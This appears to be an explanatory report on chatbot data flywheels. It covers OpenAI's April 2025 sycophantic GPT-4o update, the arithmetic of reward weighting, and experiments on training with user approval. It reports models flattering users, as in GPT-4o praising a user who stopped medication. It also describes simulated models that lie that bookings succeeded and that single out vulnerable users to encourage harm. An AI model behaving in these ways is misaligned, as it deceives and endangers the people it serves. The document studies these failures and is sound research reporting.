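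*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026), which is about competition law, argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated and who can use them. Its main case is Google's search monopoly. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, one firm can take the whole market once the strength of the data feedback loop passes a threshold. Neither work shows that chatbots have reached that threshold.

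### What weakens the advantage

Developers largely can't train on the most valuable private data. The unpublished business knowledge that Dong and colleagues have in mind is mostly held by companies, and the big developers exclude business accounts from training by default. Tencent avoided this problem by using data from its own staff. Other developers are left with consumer use, where reactions are noisy. In the BlenderBot project, a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings performed worse than one trained on far fewer paid ratings.

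In mathematics and much of programming, rivals can also train without user data, using generated tasks whose answers a program checks. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* goes further and argues that open and commercial data markets already give newcomers what they need. That argument is more convincing for pretraining text than for fresh interaction logs, which companies seldom sell.

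Research from 2026 shows that small teams can get some of the benefit from other companies' users. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved open models with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. Most of the gains were small. One version of Olmo 3 rose from 34.3 to 35.2 on AlpacaEval and another from 50.4 to 51.8, although the smaller of two Qwen models gained 8.2 points. Peng and colleagues also used WildChat to train reward models with 4 and 8 billion weights that beat some conventional ones with 70 billion. But public logs become outdated, and WildChat's answers came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

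None of this shows how far open-weight developers as a group lag behind because they lack users. A benchmark gap between an open model and ChatGPT would also reflect differences in computing power, staff and pretraining data, and many open-weight developers run popular chatbots themselves. Composer 2 is a more instructive case because Cursor, the company with the interaction data, didn't do the first round of training. It built the model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5.

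The division of labour between model developers and the businesses that build on their models may matter more than the size of any one company's logs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a business running its product on someone else's model builds its own flywheel from user responses, tests and adjustments. Much of what it learns applies only to that model family, which makes switching expensive, so the developer can keep the business as a customer without seeing its users' conversations.

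## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is one of the most thoroughly documented public failures of a deployment data flywheel. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The company withdrew the update within days of releasing it because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

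### From release to rollback

Much of that record comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a brief one from the week of the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer one from 2 May. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which needed no retraining. On Monday 28 April they began returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

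Meanwhile, users had posted many examples on social media. One had asked about a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke present. Willison's (2025) *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a blog post about the incident, quotes the model calling the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" and praising the user's planning of production, safety and marketing. According to the user, the model also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

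In the other, more worrying example, a screenshot shows a user telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals. The model replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". An editor at The Verge who entered the same text got a more measured answer, according to an article that techyes reposted. Replies vary between attempts, and the editor may have tried after the system prompt changed. Screenshots show what the model could say but not how often it said it, and OpenAI's posts don't give a rate.

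The version that OpenAI restored had the same fault to a lesser degree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the April version HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for less than a week, so it can hardly account for most of these cases.

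### A new reward and a weaker old one

To build a ChatGPT update, OpenAI separately tests many small changes to training and then combines them in one model. During reinforcement learning, it uses several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each reward affects how the model behaves.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did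 so broadly.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. The obvious experiment would repeat the April training with every change except that reward, then measure how much flattery remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but their article has no data on this either.

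The thumbs reward may not have been the whole cause. GG was already too flattering, and OpenAI says it added the reward only in the next update. The system prompt may also have contributed. VentureBeat (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on 28 April that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison suspects that OpenAI removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but the company has not confirmed this. OpenAI's 2 May post mentions the prompt only as a remedy.

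OpenAI's two posts leave it unclear how new this use of ratings was. The first describes thumbs data as a normal part of shaping its models, while the second calls the thumbs reward an addition. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, after collecting them for years. OpenAI may have used them less directly, for instance to compare finished versions.

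### When flattery wins

An invented example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. A user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer that points out the flaws scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}}=0.8(1-w)+0.5w=0.8-0.3w,$$

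$$R_{\text{flattering}}=0.6(1-w)+0.9w=0.6+0.3w.$$

The flattering answer wins when $0.6w>0.2$, which means when approval has more than one third of the weight.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33⅓% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

RL makes the flattering answer more likely, instead of the honest one, once the weight passes the threshold. An engineer who raised the weight from 30% to 40% to make the model more pleasant would switch training from favoring the honest answer to this request to favoring the flattering one.

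The threshold differs between requests. If the honest answer leads by $a$ on the primary reward and the flattering one leads by $b$ on approval, it is

$$w^*=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A wrong but agreeable answer to a maths problem might score 0.8 lower than the correct answer on the primary reward. If it scored the same 0.4 higher on approval, approval would need more than two thirds of the weight for the wrong answer to get the higher total. For a poem or a personal dilemma, the primary reward may barely separate the two answers. If the agreeable answer scored only 0.02 lower on it, approval would need less than 5% of the weight. A model can therefore become much more flattering about people's poems while its maths scores stay the same.

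The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined. Suppose approval has 25% of the weight. Memory lets the flattering answer mention the user's past successes, which raises its approval score from 0.9 to 1.0. Fresher data raise its primary reward from 0.6 to 0.65.

| Changes in place | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval reward only | 0.725 | 0.675 |
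| With memory | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| With fresher data | 0.725 | 0.713 |
| With both | 0.725 | 0.738 |

An engineer who tested memory and fresher data separately would see the honest answer score higher in each test. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores, so the example shows only that OpenAI's explanation is coherent.

### Why the checks failed

OpenAI tested the candidate with offline evaluations, safety tests, hands-on use and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as a person asking for an opinion on a business plan.

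OpenAI could have avoided this gap. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

HH did better in the A/B test. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and four employees told the *Times* that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. But HH was trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so it should do well on a test that counts them, and the result gave OpenAI little independent evidence about whether the approval was deserved.

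After release, the reaction looked quite different, at least online. The people who complained on social media were not a random sample of users either, and many others may have still liked the new version. In its first post, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being called a genius once but find it tiresome or suspicious by the tenth time, and a rating of a single reply can't record that change.

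OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The employees' account is more damaging because it means OpenAI had identified the problem before release.

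In either version, managers had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. They went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It said it would give hands-on testing more influence, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check models more closely against the Model Spec. It also planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In the earlier post, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

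OpenAI was using a sycophancy test by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. This comparison may overstate the improvement, since GPT-5's training used a similar score. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests used real traffic, but OpenAI doesn't report how common such replies were to begin with.

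OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no sycophancy score. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which cover later default models, list no sycophancy test in their tables of contents. OpenAI may still run one internally, but outsiders can't follow the trend. Anthropic, by contrast, has published rates. In a passage that Willison quotes, it reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

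Instead, OpenAI's system cards cover more specific harms. In October 2025, OpenAI said that working with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced by 65% to 80% the responses that fell short of its standards. Since GPT-5.1, its standard pre-release tests have covered mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

It is harder to tell whether poor results on these tests stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 even though both versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. In August 2026 it released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new version's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments.

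That decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also gave live results more weight than a warning from another source. This time, though, OpenAI was measuring the harm itself instead of the model's popularity, and it disclosed the warning. The live evidence may still have been weak, since OpenAI had cautioned with GPT-5.1 that such responses are so rare, and its A/B tests so small, that the online estimates have wide error bars.

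OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. The tests were part of a response to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a flattering chatbot. The company would also have little reason to announce a launch it had stopped.

OpenAI has a better record on communication. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for incremental updates, including an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In April 2025, the company did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users can also now choose among several personalities. There is less evidence of the alpha phase or the greater role for hands-on testing. The GPT-5.1 card, for example, reports test scores and A/B results but no testers' impressions.

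There is also little public evidence on long-term satisfaction, and the pressure to increase use continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to some users until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

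### Feedback or the decisions about it

One view is that user feedback itself caused the incident. People reward flattery, and Meta found a related bias in thumbs ratings, which favoured pleasantries at the end of a conversation. Fortune (2025) quotes Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI research group at Stanford, as saying that fully addressing sycophancy would need substantial changes to how developers train models.

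The other view is that OpenAI's mistakes were how it weighted the feedback and its decision to launch. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, and in the invented example the approval reward does no harm at 20% of the weight. Willison thinks the biggest error was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had sensed a problem.

The second view has more support. OpenAI has admitted that the launch was a mistake, whereas the effect of the thumbs reward is still a plausible guess. The company had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, so a bias in users' ratings should not have been a surprise. Its later remedy, a separate sycophancy score, fits this view too, because it can restrain flattery without discarding users' feedback. In the example with 40% of the weight on approval, any penalty above 0.04 on the flattering answer would make the honest one score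 higher again.

But biased feedback also affects the choice of which model to release. OpenAI had narrowed its candidates to a handful, and HH stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred it and came back more often. A company that repeatedly picks the most popular candidate can end up selecting for flattery, even if its training rewards include no user ratings.

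## What happens when models are trained for user approval

The GPT-4o update was one case of a more general problem, parts of which researchers have tested under controlled conditions. Users rate an answer by how it looks to them at the time. They may miss a mistake in it, or make a decision based on it that they regret a month later, when the rating is already in the training data.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace much of this gap to prediction. People who rate advice are partly rating the future they expect, and the advice has shaped that expectation. In simplified form, suppose that after reading answer $y$ a user takes action $a_y$ and gives each possible situation $s$ a probability $b(s\mid y)$. If $P(s)$ is the actual probability and $U$ is the value to the user, then

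$$\text{approval}=\sum_s b(s\mid y)\,U(s,a_y),\qquad \text{benefit}=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a_y).$$

An answer can raise approval by helping the user choose well or by making them too optimistic about their choice. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about one that has a 10% chance of having it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing, and approval and benefit are both 0. If it falsely assures the shopper, leaving them 90% sure that the television is suitable, they buy it. Approval, based on the shopper's belief, is then 0.8, but the expected benefit, based on the real odds, is −0.8.

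People also approve wrong answers. Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more of a model's faulty programs after it was trained on human preferences. The effect was larger on reading-comprehension questions, where the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%, though the model had become no better at the task.

Real use shows signs of the same tension. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million Claude conversations for the potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or script personal decisions for them. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.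 Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me". The link with ratings may not be causal, since people who rely heavily on a chatbot may also rate it more generously.

### How people rate an answer that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

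The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to take one side or the other. The table shows how the supportive reply changed the average ratings, compared with the critical one, in the first and third experiments:

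| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

A developer who trained on those quality ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. In the remaining experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who believed it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups' judgement equally.

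The comparison probably makes the effect of flattery look larger than it is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some of the difference may therefore come from the harsh chatbot making people feel guilty. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves.

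Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These results suggest that flattery has less effect when the alternative is neutral. They don't conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who measured different outcomes.

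The finding that people prefer flattery was better supported. After short chats with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which people rated sycophantic responses as better, although talking to such models had made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Those participants also came to think more highly of themselves, an effect that Ibrahim and colleagues did not find when people compared themselves with the average person. Cheng and Lee co-wrote the Ibrahim study, so it is not an independent replication.

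Warning users about sycophancy doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict, and showed some of them a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it. It did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the confidence intervals leave room for a small benefit.

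### What changed when Meta trained on hearts

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough positive examples to learn from. Giving hearts more weight when training the language model brought more of them, but also made the model less helpful and led it to say goodbye needlessly.

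The researchers checked the reward model offline before training with it. For ten earlier versions of the assistant, they compared the average score it gave to responses to 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the live rate of hearts. The correlation was 0.95, and they suggest using the score to help decide which versions to release. But none of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. For later versions that were, the score still predicted the direction of the change in hearts, but it was less certain that a heart still meant the assistant had done something useful.

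Each version received at least a million prompts in the live test. The gain was 9.7% with the smaller weight (confidence interval roughly 1% to 19%) and 28% with the larger weight (19% to 37%). Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, although one person can send many. The real uncertainty is therefore greater, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

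The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. In one example, when a user said they were having a bad day, the ordinary model asked what was on their mind, while the response that scored higher for hearts reassured them that tough times pass and listed resources. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so training on it rewarded accuracy only weakly.

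### Finding the users who reward harm

A model could do more damage if it learned which users would reward bad advice. Testing this on real people would be expensive and in some cases unethical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated the users with other language models. They started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model, and trained it further in rounds with KTO. Each round used the best- and worst-rated of the model's latest conversations with the simulated users.

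In one of the four settings, users wanted support for a harmful impulse, such as returning to drugs, and rated the model well if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would drop the request. The other two settings involved advice about risky choices and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and larger Gemma 2 models showed it too.

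The researchers then made most users in the first setting give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A little arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply raises the reward by $g$ with susceptible users, who make up a share $f$ of the total, and lowers it by $l$ with the rest. The average change is

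$$fg-(1-f)l$$

if the model gives the harmful reply to everyone, and $fg$ if it gives it only to susceptible users. With $f=0.02$, $g=0.6$ and $l=0.8$, the first is −0.772 and the second is +0.012. Training therefore discourages general harm but still slightly rewards targeted harm, and it would do so for any $f$ above zero, provided the model can tell the users apart. In a real product, the conversation itself or a memory of earlier ones could supply the clues.

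Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data changed the behaviour very little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but none of the variants worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Filtering removed the obvious cases but left borderline ones that could still teach the model harmful habits.

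Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem as well. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

These experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit such users if they exist and it can recognise them, but not how many real people would reward the same behaviour, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic. In the setting with risky choices, users who took the harmful option always had a good experience. A company would also normally combine user feedback with other rewards, which might have penalised the worst replies.

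A related simulation suggests the pattern isn't limited to chatbots. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang and colleagues avoid months of waiting by simulating the outcome. A simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't make it look better through false assurances.

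When the researchers trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the real value to shoppers fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose. They then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
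| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a company that relies on instant ratings, because it doesn't show that one chatbot is much worse.

Hindsight ratings can also miss problems. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect that the chatbot had talked them out of a good product. The method might therefore not catch the evasive booking assistant. Shopping is also easy to simulate, since a program can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating what would happen if someone left their job or stopped speaking to their brother is much harder.

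Real outcomes would be better evidence, but they are hard to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users for a second rating when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Most changes in trust were decreases. But the study had only eight participants and 71 follow-up ratings, and the extension needs access to people's browsing and email.

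### Measuring satisfaction over weeks

A developer can also look at longer periods. Return visits are easy to count, and Han and colleagues name them as a possible future reward. But Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so training on this measure could make sycophancy worse.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept finding it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, so a log of their activity would probably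 not have shown the difference.

The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so detecting it reliably takes roughly 390 people per version. A test of that size is feasible before a major release, but the measure is much less useful as a training reward, because nobody can tell which of a person's many conversations lowered their satisfaction. Han and colleagues similarly note that return visits are hard to predict from any single response.

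### Expert raters and limits on user rewards

Meta kept annotators' preferences as the main reward for its chat characters. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't adapt its flattery to that person, but it can still learn what works on annotators in general, as results from Wen and colleagues suggest. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, which found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Williams and colleagues used that dataset as safety data, which may partly explain why it helped so little. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes favoured the more disempowering response.

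Expert raters therefore need enough time and a way to check facts, or their judgements will be just another measure of approval.

The simplest remedy is to limit the weight on user signals, though at Meta this only reduced the problem. The smaller weight on hearts avoided the repeated goodbyes, but the share of messages containing "bye" still rose to 2.0%, an increase more than half as large as the one seen with the larger weight.

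Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule, counting hearts only if a response also scores well for helpfulness. In the earlier example of the weak business idea, a minimum of 0.7 on the primary reward would rule out the flattering answer, which scored 0.6, however much users liked it.

Both remedies depend on another reward that penalises the bad answer. If no other reward penalises a harmful reply that susceptible users like, training will favour that reply with those users even when approval has very little weight.

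## When a model's own text returns as training data

Models wrote much of the text in a flywheel's logs. Training on that text can pass an old version's habits and mistakes to later versions, even if every rating is honest.

If an assistant overuses the phrase "a rich tapestry", the phrase can return to the training data in four ways. The developer may select a response containing the phrase as an example for the new model to imitate. The developer may also use the conversation as a training prompt, so that the phrase appears in earlier turns while the new model is trained to write the next reply. A user may paste in an essay by another company's chatbot that also overuses the phrase, and ask for corrections. And people who have read the phrase often enough may start using it themselves.

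The last two routes put model text on the user's side of the log, where it looks human-written. Developers don't normally train an assistant to imitate its users, so this text influences the model less directly. It changes the requests the model is trained to answer and, if people's tastes change too, the responses they reward.

### Copying from earlier turns

A chatbot rereads the conversation, including its own responses, before each reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes "context pollution", in which errors, invented facts and quirks of style carry over from one response to the next. For example, a user planning a trip to Georgia may get advice about Atlanta, explain that they meant the country, and still get prices in dollars three turns later.

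*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality. If $U_t$ stands for the user's messages so far and $A_{t-1}$ for the assistant's earlier responses, then on average

$$P(\text{correct}\mid U_t,A_{t-1})<P(\text{correct}\mid U_t).$$

The paper cites an experiment in which leaving out the assistant's responses recovered much of the lost accuracy. The inequality applies to tasks that users explain bit by bit, but it can't hold for every conversation, because a request to shorten the second paragraph makes no sense without the earlier response.

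Training may turn this copying into a lasting tendency. Nie and colleagues use this to explain Meta's emoji experiment, in which emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during RL although the reward model couldn't detect them.

Copying alone doesn't explain the rise. The earlier turns were in the model's prompts from the first step, so if it had only been matching them, its emoji use should not have more than doubled by the end. The reward model may have given higher scores to an excitable tone that tends to come with emojis. Meta could have distinguished between the two explanations by repeating the run with emojis removed from the prompts, but Nie and colleagues don't report such a run.

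A simple calculation shows what copying could do over many versions. Suppose a model uses 0.2 emojis per reply when the history has none, and each emoji per reply in the history adds $c$ more. If version $t$ averages $e_t$ emojis and its conversations become the next version's prompts, then

$$e_{t+1}=0.2+c\,e_t.$$

The average settles at 0.4 when $c=0.5$ and at 2 when $c=0.9$. When $c$ is 1 or above, it keeps rising. Whether a quirk levels off therefore depends on how strongly each version copies the last.

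Model text that users paste in is much harder to measure, because logs record it as the user's writing. No published estimate seems to exist for any chatbot. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's data.

### Model collapse

The best-studied route is training a model on its own responses. Facebook's self-feeding chatbot got much worse after just one round of training to imitate its own replies. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied many rounds in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They use the term model collapse for the gradual loss of information about the original data as each generation trains on its predecessor's output. Rare material disappears first. Later, the output becomes much less varied and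 bears little resemblance to the original data.

Training a model on its predecessor's text introduces errors, mainly through sampling. The text is a finite sample of what the earlier model could produce, and anything missing from the sample is also missing from the next model's training data. Limited model capacity and imperfect training methods add further errors.

The simplest demonstration uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a variance of 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new bell curve. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. If the variance estimate is

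$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar x)^2,$$

it comes out slightly too low on average, because the sample mean $\bar x$ lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ in each generation. With $n=100$, it falls to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, after 100 generations.

Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, as Shumailov and colleagues do in their proof. The expected variance then stays at 1 in every generation, but they prove that the variance in any single run eventually goes to zero. This happens because random changes multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs have much more and keep the average at 1.

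*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. If each generation fits a bell curve to a million numbers drawn from the previous one, the curve would take about a million generations to narrow substantially.

They also calculate how quickly words disappear if each model knows only how often each word occurs. For a large body of text, their formula gives these chances that a word is still present:

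| Occurrences in the original text | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

Rare words, such as the name of an uncommon disease or a small town, disappear first, while common words last a long time. Real language models also learn from related words and contexts, so these figures illustrate the pattern but don't predict how fast ChatGPT would forget anything.

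Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model, using Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on text that the previous one wrote. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

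### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most work on collapse unrealistically assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. They trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. The models' error on the original stories rose with each generation when model-generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the generated stories to all the earlier data.

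They explain the difference with a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the new data are a shrinking part of the total, so round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first. These sums show the difference after 20 rounds, with the error after the first round set to 1:

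| How the data change | Error after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace old | 20.0 | Grows steadily |
| Only model output, but more of it each round | 3.6 | Grows slowly without limit |
| New data join all old data | 1.6 | Never exceeds about 1.64 |

The middle row shows that a growing dataset helps but doesn't explain the whole benefit. The error stays bounded only if the original data remain.

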